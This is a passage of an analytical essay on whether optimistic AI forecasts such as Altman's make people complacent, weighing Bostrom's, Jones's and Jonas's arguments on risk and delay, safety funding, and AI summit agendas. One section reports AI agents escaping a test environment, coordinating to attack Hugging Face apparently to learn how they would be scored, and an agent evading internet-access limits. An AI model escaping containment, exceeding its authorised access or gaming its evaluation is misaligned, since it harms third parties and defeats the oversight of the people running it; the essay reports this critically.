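Critics often treat the charge that Altman's forecast is wrong and the charge that publishing it makes people less vigilant as one, but they are separate. A wrong forecast does little harm if nobody believes it, and a forecast can be accurate and still do harm if the good outcome depends on people staying alert. Suppose engineers keep an old dam safe by inspecting it every week, and a newspaper correctly predicts that it will hold. If the engineers read this and stop inspecting the dam, it may burst.

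Events can test at least part of Altman's forecast. His prediction that AI would produce new insights in 2026 has held up well. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by December that year, an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, had thrown mathematicians into disarray. His hope that progress would be uneventful held up much less well, because in July OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's computers. Most of the essay concerns the 2030s, and if superintelligence turns out to be catastrophic, nobody may be left to check that part of the forecast.

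Events can't settle the charge that the essay makes people less vigilant about AI risk. Toscano and Stone showed voters the essay's line about a vastly better future, but someone can agree with that line and still want strict rules for AI.

Altman's own theory of adaptation gives the critics some support. If people quickly get used to wonders, they may also get used to alarming incidents, whether or not they are hopeful about AI. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (September 2026) reported his remark that "you get used to anything". He was talking about the strain of running OpenAI amid worries about safety, so he may have meant only that he copes, but the remark is uncomfortable coming from somebody whose job includes noticing danger.

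### The attack on Hugging Face and the pauses that followed

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

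On 25 July Altman said on a podcast that humanity was now in the singularity and that it would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) sets this remark beside the attack and disputes that the singularity has begun. Of all Altman's statements, this one best fits the charge of complacency, because he had just learned that his company could not contain its agents and was still publicly delighted.

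OpenAI then became more cautious. In August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September 2026 post "Path to Astra". Days later it began a limited release of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for its cyberattack capability, with safeguards that block advanced hacking requests. Just before the release, Altman told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody".

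On 20 September an agent in another training run got around limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

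On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the essay "People must remain in control of the future". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and these limits could rise as confidence in safety grows. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each new capability threshold.

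Altman's position changed along with his tone. In 2025 he planned to align superintelligence and then spread it widely. He and Brockman later argued that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. They also said that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable, though in 2025 Altman had told readers that the dark parts of the path were "receding fast". Altman admitted that limits were "not a natural position for me". In an interview reported in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, he said it would be "very bad" if companies treated the next four years like the last four.

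Landymore remarked sarcastically that it was a pity nobody was in a position to do something about Altman's worry. The day after calling for limits, Altman spoke of a "new renaissance" at an Amazon conference, as Business Standard reported in *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He expected progress to speed up again in 2027 and said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing known in the universe. Someone can consistently expect great benefits from a technology and want limits on it, but a reader who saw only one of these messages would get a very different idea of how worried Altman is from a reader who saw only the other.

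### Complacency inside a company

OpenAI's pauses are better evidence of caution than Altman's essays, because they cost money. Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost". According to Business Today, Brockman also said that OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security. Complacent managers would have been less likely to give up so much. At the least, "The Gentle Singularity" did not stop OpenAI from slowing down a year later.

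However, the pauses came after the incidents. If a quarter of the projects could wait while engineers secured the company's systems, OpenAI had probably done too little about security before July. Kawall would call that complacent only if managers had ignored evidence, such as staff warnings about the test environment. Careful companies make mistakes too, and outsiders see only the failures that became public, not the attacks that good security prevented.

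The motive for the pauses is also uncertain. By September the company had journalists, senators and angry partners to think about. Managers who slowed down only to protect OpenAI's reputation could still be complacent in Kawall's sense. In the November essay, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. That promise is even harder to judge, because the company has not yet had to choose.

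The record also doesn't show what effect "The Gentle Singularity" had. OpenAI's engineers know more about the state of alignment than Altman told his readers, so they had little reason to learn about it from his blog. His optimism might still have influenced which projects got staff, but investors and rival companies were pushing in the same direction. His gloomier writing is no better guide to the company's conduct. He was most afraid in 2015, and he helped found OpenAI to build the technology he feared before the end of that year.

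Internal records from before July 2026 would help settle the question, since they could show how many people worked on containing agents, who raised doubts, and whether managers ever delayed a test because of those doubts. The way OpenAI ends a pause would also be evidence. The Associated Press reported in September that the company would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. An overconfident company could meet that condition too early, so an outside evaluator's approval would be a much better sign that OpenAI was not fooling itself.

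## Whether a better future is a reason for caution or for haste

A reader who believes Amodei's forecast of cured diseases, or Altman's of abundance, might conclude that humanity now has more to lose and should slow down until AI is safe, or that developers should hurry because every year of delay withholds cures from people who need them. The earlier arithmetic of value, risk and effort doesn't settle this, because a more valuable future raises both the benefit of protecting it and the loss from waiting for it. Philosophers and economists who have worked on the question disagree mainly about whose lives count, and about whether a postponed good future is lost or just arrives later.

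### If the future could be vast

The best-known argument for caution starts out as an argument for haste. *Astronomical Waste* (Nick Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost if humanity delays settling space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, more than ten trillion lives would be lost for every second of delay. If people could also exist as simulated minds on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. Bostrom's argument requires only that the figures be huge. They seem to make faster technology more urgent than anything else.

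Bostrom then considers existential risk, the risk of an outcome that destroys intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduces its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically change the date of space settlement by years or decades. Delay would therefore lose a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. If the good future lasted a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of it, the same as the expected loss from a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of extinction. He estimates that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On this reasoning, a better future is no reason to hurry, because it increases the loss from delay and the loss from extinction in the same proportion.

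The argument assumes that people who might one day exist matter as well as those who already do, and that happiness in the distant future counts for nearly as much as happiness now. It also leaves out the chance that a war, a pandemic or some other disaster destroys civilization before anyone launches a superintelligence, which Binder (2021) adds in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. With that risk included, waiting another year makes sense only if the extra safety work improves the odds of a safe launch by more than that year's other dangers take away. If those dangers amount to 0.1% a year and a launch now would be 95% likely to be safe, waiting a year makes sense if it raises that chance by at least a tenth of a percentage point. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Someone who gives future people this much weight may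 therefore still launch before the risk reaches zero.

### If mainly people now alive count

Many people don't think that failing to create a happy person wrongs anyone. On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for particular people, mainly those alive today. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this view, the speed of progress matters as well as its safety if people now alive could live to enjoy a transformed world but most will die before it arrives.

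In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who will die soon without the operation. Critics often compare it to Russian roulette instead. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

In his simplest calculation, people now alive would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching superintelligence at once would then lengthen the average life if the chance x of killing everybody were below about 97%, because (1 − x) × 1,400 must exceed 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would drop to 33%.

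These limits compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom then considers waiting while safety work reduces the risk. The table shows some of the waiting times that maximize the life expectancy of people now alive, taken from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each yearly cut is a share of the remaining risk.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
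|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is worthwhile only if it adds enough safety. By Bostrom's figures, it is best to launch immediately even at a 50% risk if safety work achieves almost nothing, but to wait nearly a decade if it cuts the risk by a tenth each year. These figures are for people who care equally about all the years of their lives. Someone who discounts future years by 3% a year, so that a year of life 24 years from now counts about half as much as this year, would wait longer. By Bostrom's formulas, she would also prefer no launch at all to an immediate one if the risk were above about 44%, compared with 97% for someone who doesn't discount.

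The two papers differ greatly on how much delay a cut in risk is worth. In the 2026 model, 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting. If the risk is 20%, a fifth of those people would have died in the launch anyway, so a year's delay loses about as many lives as two percentage points of added risk. A one-point cut in the risk is therefore worth about six months of delay, compared with more than 10 million years in the 2003 paper.

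Even six months is probably too short. Bostrom gets the 2.5% by spreading 40 years of remaining life evenly, which gives a child and her grandmother the same chance of dying next year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, less than 1% of the world's population. At that rate, a one-point cut in the risk would justify a delay of more than a year and a half. The death rate will rise as populations age, but over the first few years the model overstates the number of deaths during a delay about threefold.

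Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He wants developers to move quickly until they can build a superintelligence and then pause before they release it fully, typically for months or a few years. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers will have the actual system to study. He thinks an earlier pause would improve safety less and could do harm, for example by driving the work to less careful countries or leading people to ignore later warnings. He says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

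Critics doubted that readers would respect that limit. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Commenters on the paper's LessWrong version objected that the calculation leaves out people's wishes for their children to be happy and for the world to continue, which should count even if only the interests of people now alive matter. Some pointed out that death isn't the worst result, since a few powerful people could use an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever. Another asked why Bostrom had given so little weight to ordinary medical research as a way to extend lives.

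Bostrom replied that he would not call the person-affecting view correct or endorse it all things considered, but that it may be one component of a more complicated ethics and so is worth examining separately. He also agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer. In his model, the main harm from delay is that people die of old age in the meantime, so a drug that slowed ageing would greatly weaken the case for haste even if AI were no safer.

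### What wealth and longer lives are worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster economic growth. He supposes that advanced AI raises growth to 10% a year, from the 2% Americans are used to, and that each year of using it carries a small chance of killing everyone. The society has to decide how many years to use it.

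Suppose another year of AI makes people 10% richer but carries a 1% chance of extinction. To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of spending. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000 and spend about $40,000 a year each, so a year of life is worth about six years of spending. The expected loss from a 1% chance of extinction is then 1% of six years' spending, or 6% of one year's. This is less than the 10% gain, so by this calculation people should go ahead with AI.

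People should eventually stop using the AI, because additional money matters less to them as they get richer. An extra $10,000 helps someone who earns $20,000 more than it helps a millionaire. The richer people are, the more money a year of life is worth to them, and the less willing they should be to risk it. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's spending, because a 1% risk is then as bad as losing 10% of that spending, which cancels the gain.

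When they reach that point depends on how fast the benefit of extra money shrinks. Suppose first that well-being rises with the logarithm of spending, so that each doubling of spending adds the same amount whether a person starts poor or rich. The value of a year of life then goes from six to ten when the natural logarithm of spending has risen by four, which means that people are e⁴, or about 55, times as rich. At 10% growth a year, this takes 40 years. With a 1% risk of extinction each year, the chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or about 67%, so this society should accept about a one in three chance of extinction.

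Now suppose the benefit of extra spending shrinks faster, and well-being equals 7 − 1/c, where c is spending compared with today's and death counts as zero. Well-being is 6 today and can't exceed 7 however rich people become. The value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches ten when c is 11/7, about 1.57. On this formula, society should use the AI for four and a half years and then stop, having become 57% richer and accepted a 4% risk of extinction. Economists often use formulas of this kind, and Jones finds them more plausible than the logarithm.

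The answer depends just as much on the size of the risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss from the first year is worth 12% of a year's spending and the gain is worth 10%, so society should never start, under either assumption. Jones chose 1% and 2% as illustrations and calls them "completely made up". Since experts' estimates of the risk differ by far more than a factor of two, nobody can use this model to show that a particular company should go ahead.

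In a richer version, Jones replaces the yearly danger with a single risk from adopting AI. He also assumes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that society should accept.

| How fast the benefit of money shrinks | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and longer lives |
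|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (almost the logarithm) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (7 − 1/c) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Unlimited wealth would raise well-being from 6 to its maximum of 7, which can justify a risk of at most one in seven, because a six-sevenths chance of 7 is worth exactly 6. People would also have grown richer without AI, and in Jones's example this halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

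Longer lives change the answer because extinction and ordinary death both take away years of life. Extra money soon stops adding much to well-being, but in Jones's model an extra year of good life is worth as much to someone who has already lived 100 years as to anyone else. Preventing ordinary deaths can therefore compensate for a much greater risk of extinction than extra money can.

The promises in a vision therefore justify different amounts of risk. On the assumptions under which the value of extra money shrinks faster, a yearly payment of $1.6 million, like the one in Plan A, could justify only a few percent of extra risk to people who already live comfortably. Amodei's lifespan of 150 years could justify much more, if the reader believes it and thinks there is no safer way to get it. Jones also notes that people in poor countries would be more willing to gamble, because money still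 adds a lot to their well-being. Rich Californians who decide for everyone may be too cautious for the poorest, or so confident of AI's benefits that they accept a risk few others would.

Jones then tries giving future generations more weight. If AI brings only unlimited wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, as one would expect from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). If AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. This conclusion differs from Bostrom's because Jones's model assumes that a society that refuses AI never gets the longer lives, while Bostrom assumed that a cautious society gets everything later.

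Jones says that he leaves out this possibility, and that it may be best to delay AI until safety work has reduced the risk as far as it can. *The AI Dilemma: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) summarizes his model and extends it so that a pause can reduce the danger. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden reported that the best choice in some cases was to pause before using AI. Jones's limits therefore apply to people who have to take the gamble now or never, and few visions give any reason to think that we are in that position.

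### Hans Jonas on forecasts of doom

Bostrom and Jones both weigh gains against losses. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) thought this was impermissible when humanity itself could be lost. His book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, argues that forecasts of doom deserve more weight than forecasts of bliss. The German title is a reply to Bloch's *The Principle of Hope*, and the book ends by criticizing modern utopianism. Berdinesen (2023), in an essay also called *The Imperative of Responsibility*, takes the book's basic thesis to be that the golden promises of technology have become a threat.

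In an earlier essay, *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas says that older moral philosophers took human nature as fixed and assumed that people could affect only those near them. Modern technology lets people change the conditions of life for distant generations, so he argues that they have a duty to find out what their actions will lead to. But their power grows faster than their ability to predict, and they must often decide without knowing the consequences.

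He then argues that mistakes have become harder to correct. Evolution proceeds by small steps and can survive many failures, whereas engineers take large steps quickly and the technologies they start gain momentum, which makes it increasingly difficult to turn back. A hopeful forecast that proves wrong may leave nobody able to try again.

Jonas's next premise limits what a person may gamble with. He accepts that nearly everything people do puts other people's interests at some risk. He also allows a leader to stake a nation's existence to save it from destruction. But he lets no one do so for the sake of improvement, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. Finally, he holds that humanity has an unconditional duty to go on existing, and that the living have no right to gamble on whether future people will ever live, because those people can't consent.

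Jonas concludes that people should act on a credible forecast of catastrophe even if a forecast of bliss is equally credible. This rule about decisions doesn't imply that catastrophe is more likely than bliss, so someone can follow it while thinking that all will probably go well. Jonas adds that people prophesy catastrophe in order to prevent it. According to Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, he calls it "the height of injustice" to mock alarmists because things turned out better than they had predicted.

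Bostrom's surgery comparison looks weaker from this position. A heart patient who chooses an operation risks her own life and can refuse, whereas a company that launches a superintelligence risks everyone's life without giving them that choice. Bostrom could reply that he also wants to save people from a great evil, since they will all die without the operation. But Jonas's exception is for threats to a whole community, and humanity continues when individuals die. Jonas also doubted that conquering death would be good for us. He thought that people who stopped dying would have to stop having children, and that a world without the young would lose its capacity to begin again.

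The usual objection is that excessive precaution is also dangerous. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Paralyzing Principle* that every choice carries risks, so a person who tried to avoid them all could neither act nor refrain from acting. A government that halts AI to prevent a catastrophe may delay a cancer drug, and the deaths of patients waiting for it are as real as deaths from an accident. Sunstein does accept that it makes sense to pay for protection against a small chance of complete disaster.

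Jonas can answer part of this, because his rule covers only threats to humanity as a whole, and a delayed drug isn't one. His rule is less helpful if humanity could also perish without advanced AI. Bostrom thinks it could, for example through engineered bioweapons that an aligned superintelligence might help stop. If developing advanced AI and forgoing it both put humanity's existence at stake, Jonas's rule forbids both, and people have to compare the probabilities after all. They also have to decide which forecasts are credible enough to count. Without some threshold, anyone could block a new technology by inventing a story in which it destroys the world.

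Jonas's strongest point, that people who risk others' lives need a better justification than a favourable average, survives these objections. Jones's calculation ignores it. He counts a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same odds. He acknowledges that many people feel the first is worse, and they should accept lower risks than the ones in his table.

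### Taking a risk and failing to see it

Someone persuaded by Jones to accept a 4% chance of killing everyone may be badly wrong, and Jonas would say she has no right to take that gamble. But she isn't complacent in Kawall's sense, because she has looked at the danger and hasn't underestimated it. Her colleague may approve the same project because he read somewhere that people always adapt. A journalist who sees only their signatures on the approval form can't tell which of them is complacent.

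If the yearly danger turns out to be 2%, the first official's own reasoning requires her to stop. Her colleague never compared the danger with anything, so the new figure gives him no particular reason to change course. Similarly, people who rely on Bostrom's advice have to be ready to pause once they can build a superintelligence. A company that quotes him on moving swiftly and then releases its system as soon as it works is following only the part of his advice that suits it.

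It therefore helps to ask people who take a risk how great they think the danger is, at what level they would stop, and what evidence shows that they are trying to reduce it. Heart patients who agree to surgery still ask about the surgeon's record. "The Gentle Singularity" contains neither an estimate nor a stopping point, so readers can't tell from it whether Altman had weighed the danger of extinction and accepted it or had stopped thinking about it. Anthropic has given a stopping point, though a vague one, by promising to stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

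A calculation can also hide complacency. Clifford's shipowner could have used a table of his ship's past voyages to show that the expected profit justified one more. Jones's result depends on whether the yearly risk is 1% or 2%, and nobody knows which is closer. A developer who settles on 1% because 2% would require him to stop makes the same mistake as the shipowner, even if his arithmetic is correct.

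## Whether visions divert attention, money and talent from reducing risk

Bostrom's case for waiting assumes that people use the extra time for safety work. The diversion claim is that hopeful visions take money and people away from that work.

The claim that positive visions harmfully divert resources from reducing risk depends on three premises: attention, money and talent are limited, work on visions draws on the same supply as safety work, and the resources that move do less good in their new use. If any of these is false for a particular grant, that grant causes no harmful diversion.

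### How much money is involved

The largest recent prize for hopeful visions is the Future Vision XPRIZE, a competition for science-fiction films of up to three minutes. It is worth $3.5 million, most of it for turning the winning entry into a feature film, according to XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*.

Funders worried about catastrophic risk also pay for positive visions. Existential Hope, a programme at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, aims to create visions that can guide technological development. The Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2023) records a $1 million grant for the programme. The funder added $290,000 later that year for Existential Hope and a related programme, and its *Foresight Institute* (2026) records another $485,000.

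The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports how much it commits each year to AI safety research, security and recruitment. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates how much other funders will give.

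| Money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Future Vision XPRIZE, 2026 | $3.5 million |
| Future of Life Institute's three grants to Foresight, 2023–2026 | $1.8 million |
| Coefficient Giving on AI safety, 2024 | $168 million |
| Coefficient Giving on AI safety, 2025 | $351 million |
| Coefficient Giving on AI safety, August 2026 alone | $352 million |
| All funders in the bulletin, expected for 2026 | About $1.8 billion |

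The bulletin's figures are best guesses and count some money twice, but the prize and the three grants together come to about 0.3% of one year's expected safety funding. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving committed about 100 times the whole XPRIZE fund.

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017, so a prize of this size would have equalled more than a third of the field's budget that year. Funding is limited at any given time, and Coefficient Giving still turns down good proposals, but funding has grown so quickly that hopeful projects cannot have used up much of it.

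### Whether the money would have gone to safety

Most of the XPRIZE donors would probably not have funded alignment research instead. Observer's *XPrize’s Peter Diamandis Funds Films to Challenge Hollywood’s Dystopian Narrative* (2026) names donors including Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, the investor Cathie Wood, and Ben Horowitz, who co-founded an investment firm with Marc Andreessen. If a tenth of the $3.5 million would otherwise have gone to safety work, the prize diverted $350,000 from it.

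The Future of Life Institute's grants are a better case for the claim that visions divert money from reducing risk, because the institute could have spent that money on reducing risk. Yet the two kinds of work are hard to separate. Will Jones's *Realising Aspirational Futures* (2024) announced two calls for proposals under the institute's programme on hopeful futures. One asked for papers on how AI will affect poverty, health, energy and climate, but the other asked for designs of global institutions to govern advanced AI, which many people would count as safety work. The Foresight Institute also funds both kinds of work. Its *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant* offered $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, more than twice the total of its three grants for hopeful work. Funders that care about a good future can also address the danger. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype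 co-founder Jaan Tallinn pays for, gave away about $34 million in 2025, about 86% of it to AI projects, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

For diversion to do harm, the money also has to do less good in its new use, and nobody has measured what hopeful projects achieve. The winning film shows how a hopeful project might do harm without taking anything from safety work. *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026) describes a film in which an 11-year-old boy recreates his late mother's voice in code, and something then emerges across the town's networks that quietly cares for everyone. Going by this synopsis, the film closely resembles what the solved-alignment claim describes, since a powerful system appears without anybody planning it and happens to be kind.

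Peter Diamandis, who founded XPRIZE, told Observer that growing fear of AI would lead to serious social unrest, and he wants optimistic films to turn the public away from that fear. If he succeeds, the effect on public opinion could matter far more than the $3.5 million. But that would support the claim that positive visions reduce urgency, not the claim that they divert resources.

### Talent

In AI safety, people are scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its own work, and that the field has more promising projects than people to do them. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022, including 600 on technical research. Readers objected that it counts only people at organisations known for safety, and so misses many academics. In a field this small, an experienced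 researcher who leaves to write utopias would be a real loss.

Positive visions seem to have diverted few people from reducing risk. The Foresight Institute lists two people with Existential Hope in their job titles, one of whom works on communications. The XPRIZE attracted more than 2,500 entries, but film-makers rarely have the skills to study deception in AI models. The clearest case of safety experts spending their time on a vision is Plan A, which came from the AI Futures Project. The analysis of the field counts that organisation as five people working on safety. That seems right, since a plan for inspecting data centres is safety work whether or not it describes a good outcome.

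The larger loss of talent may be to AI companies, which can pay far more than nonprofits. Someone inspired by *Machines of Loving Grace* might take a job building more capable models instead of studying their dangers. This is the most plausible form of the diversion claim but also the least tested, because no survey of recruits separates the influence of such an essay from that of the salary.

### When warnings were accused of distracting

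Researchers have studied more closely the opposite accusation, that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. Many critics made this accusation in 2023, after the open letter calling for a pause. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that prioritizing hypothetical dangers would divert money and legislators' attention from present ones.

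Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect on individual opinions, and early evidence suggests none on institutions either. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant.

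Google searches showed no general loss of interest in present harms either. After adjusting for interest in AI as a whole, a one-standard-deviation rise in searches about extinction risk went with a rise of about 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of about 0.3 in searches about copyright. For most other topics the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. These figures are weak evidence because the adjustment assumes that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which is unlikely. Another weakness of the grant evidence is that funding for present harms grew while all interest in AI was growing, and it might have grown faster without the warnings.

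Still, some critics changed their minds, including the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. He said he had been wrong that fears of extinction distract from AI's present harms, either in public opinion or in politics, where campaigners on the two issues had often benefited from each other's work. Worries do compete, however, when an opponent picks out the weakest of several arguments and ignores the rest.

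The evidence about warnings applies only partly to hopeful visions. People worried about bias and people worried about extinction often want compatible things, such as outside testing and a slower release of new models. But someone who wants cures as soon as possible may want faster development, which conflicts with slowing down.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have clearly changed what they choose to put on the agenda at international AI summits. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A week earlier the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had warned that in the most extreme case humanity could lose control of AI completely. Of the summit's four discussions about risk, three dealt with catastrophic dangers and one with democracy, rights and fairness. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the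 European Union recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The title of the next meeting, the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, no longer included the word "safety", though the declaration still called for "safe, innovative and inclusive AI". At the summit, sixteen companies also promised to publish plans for handling severe risks.

At France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. The American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and Britain complained that it did too little on national security. India held its AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, under the headings "People, Planet and Progress".

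Hopeful essays may have caused the AI summits' shift away from safety, since Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* both appeared between Seoul and Paris. But the summits had dropped "safety" from their title before either essay was published, and Sunak still held a summit about catastrophe at Bletchley two weeks after Andreessen's manifesto came out. Amodei called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and wanted the next one to give more attention to the risks.

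Commercial interest and rivalry between states explain more of the change in summit themes than positive visions do. Macron wanted companies to build data centres in France, and Vance wanted America to keep its lead. India, as a developing country, had its own reasons to care about the uses of AI. Hosts choose the themes, so part of the change may reflect who was hosting.

The 2023 Bletchley summit's focus on safety may have been an exception. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as an inevitable, disruptive force that they had to lead. Their promises created pressure for more investment, which then had to pay off. If governments saw AI mainly as an economic opportunity before 2023, the Paris summit was partly a return to that view.

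### How rival stories narrow the choices

Oldenburg and Papyshev suggest that a vision could also affect an agenda by changing which policies seem reasonable. Besides MIRI's warning and Andreessen's manifesto, they examine a statement by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which wants marginalised communities to help decide what gets built and to be free to refuse it. They argue that each text treats the future as nearly fixed unless people adopt the remedy it proposes. MIRI's remedy is a global "off switch", Andreessen's is free markets, and the institute's is a transfer of power from the elites who now control research.

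On this account, an official who accepts Andreessen's story sees a safety rule mainly as a delay. Oldenburg and Papyshev find a similar view in the 2025 American order "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which presents AI as a race between nations and regulation as a possible obstacle. The 2023 order had instead decided which models needed oversight by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Oldenburg and Papyshev criticise this approach too, because danger also depends on how people use a system.

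They say the newer order fits both corporate lobbying and nationalist ideas about technology, and admit that they don't know how such stories reach policymakers. Since they chose one text for each movement and did not interview officials, they show that the stories resemble the policies but not that the stories influenced them. An industry that already opposed regulation could have picked up Andreessen's language because it was useful. They recommend interviews, which might show whether officials changed their minds after reading a vision or used it to defend a decision they had already made.

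Their argument also applies to warnings. If a frightening story convinces a minister that only a worldwide halt will help, she may lose interest in smaller measures she could pass this year.

### People whom warnings would not reach

Visions might also bring in more money and people. If half of the Future of Life Institute's $485,000 grant would otherwise have gone to safety work, the hopeful programme would make up the loss by attracting one new donor who gave $242,500 to safety work.

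The Future of Life Institute seems to believe that hopeful messages can recruit people. Its *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* offers up to $5 million to groups that educate the public and bring new people into "the fight for positive AI futures". The institute makes a similar offer to religious groups for campaigns, debates and workshops. A congregation that ignored a lecture about rogue machines may well respond to an invitation to shape a good future. But neither call includes any measure of who joined, and the institute would need to compare hopeful invitations with alarming ones to learn which work better.

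Recent growth in safety funding has come more from alarm than from positive visions. Coefficient Giving attributes its increase in funding to the speed of AI progress, the rising revenue of AI companies and the chance that transformative AI will arrive within a few years. It also expects new donors and wants organisations to be ready to use their money.

Optimism about AI does indirectly fund some safety work. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists an expected $250 million for AI safety in 2026, up from nothing in 2025, from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation's wealth depends on what investors expect OpenAI to earn, so it can spend more on safety when they are more optimistic about AI. That optimism also funds the company's next models.

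## Atoms for Peace and the nuclear optimism of the 1950s

In 1953 American officials spent months preparing to tell the public frankly how dangerous nuclear weapons had become, but then offered mostly a hopeful picture of atomic energy. Historians can now read the declassified papers behind that choice and see what followed over seventy years, which nobody can yet do for visions of AI.

### Project Candor

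In 1952 President Truman appointed a panel to rethink disarmament. Its chair was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The panel reported in January 1953, as Dwight Eisenhower was taking office, and warned that the Soviet Union would one day have "enough" bombs to destroy American civilization, however many more the United States had. According to NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), lecture notes from an online course, the panel thought that 600 bombs might be enough and that the Soviets could have them within a few years. It also thought American air defences were unlikely to stop even one attacker in five.

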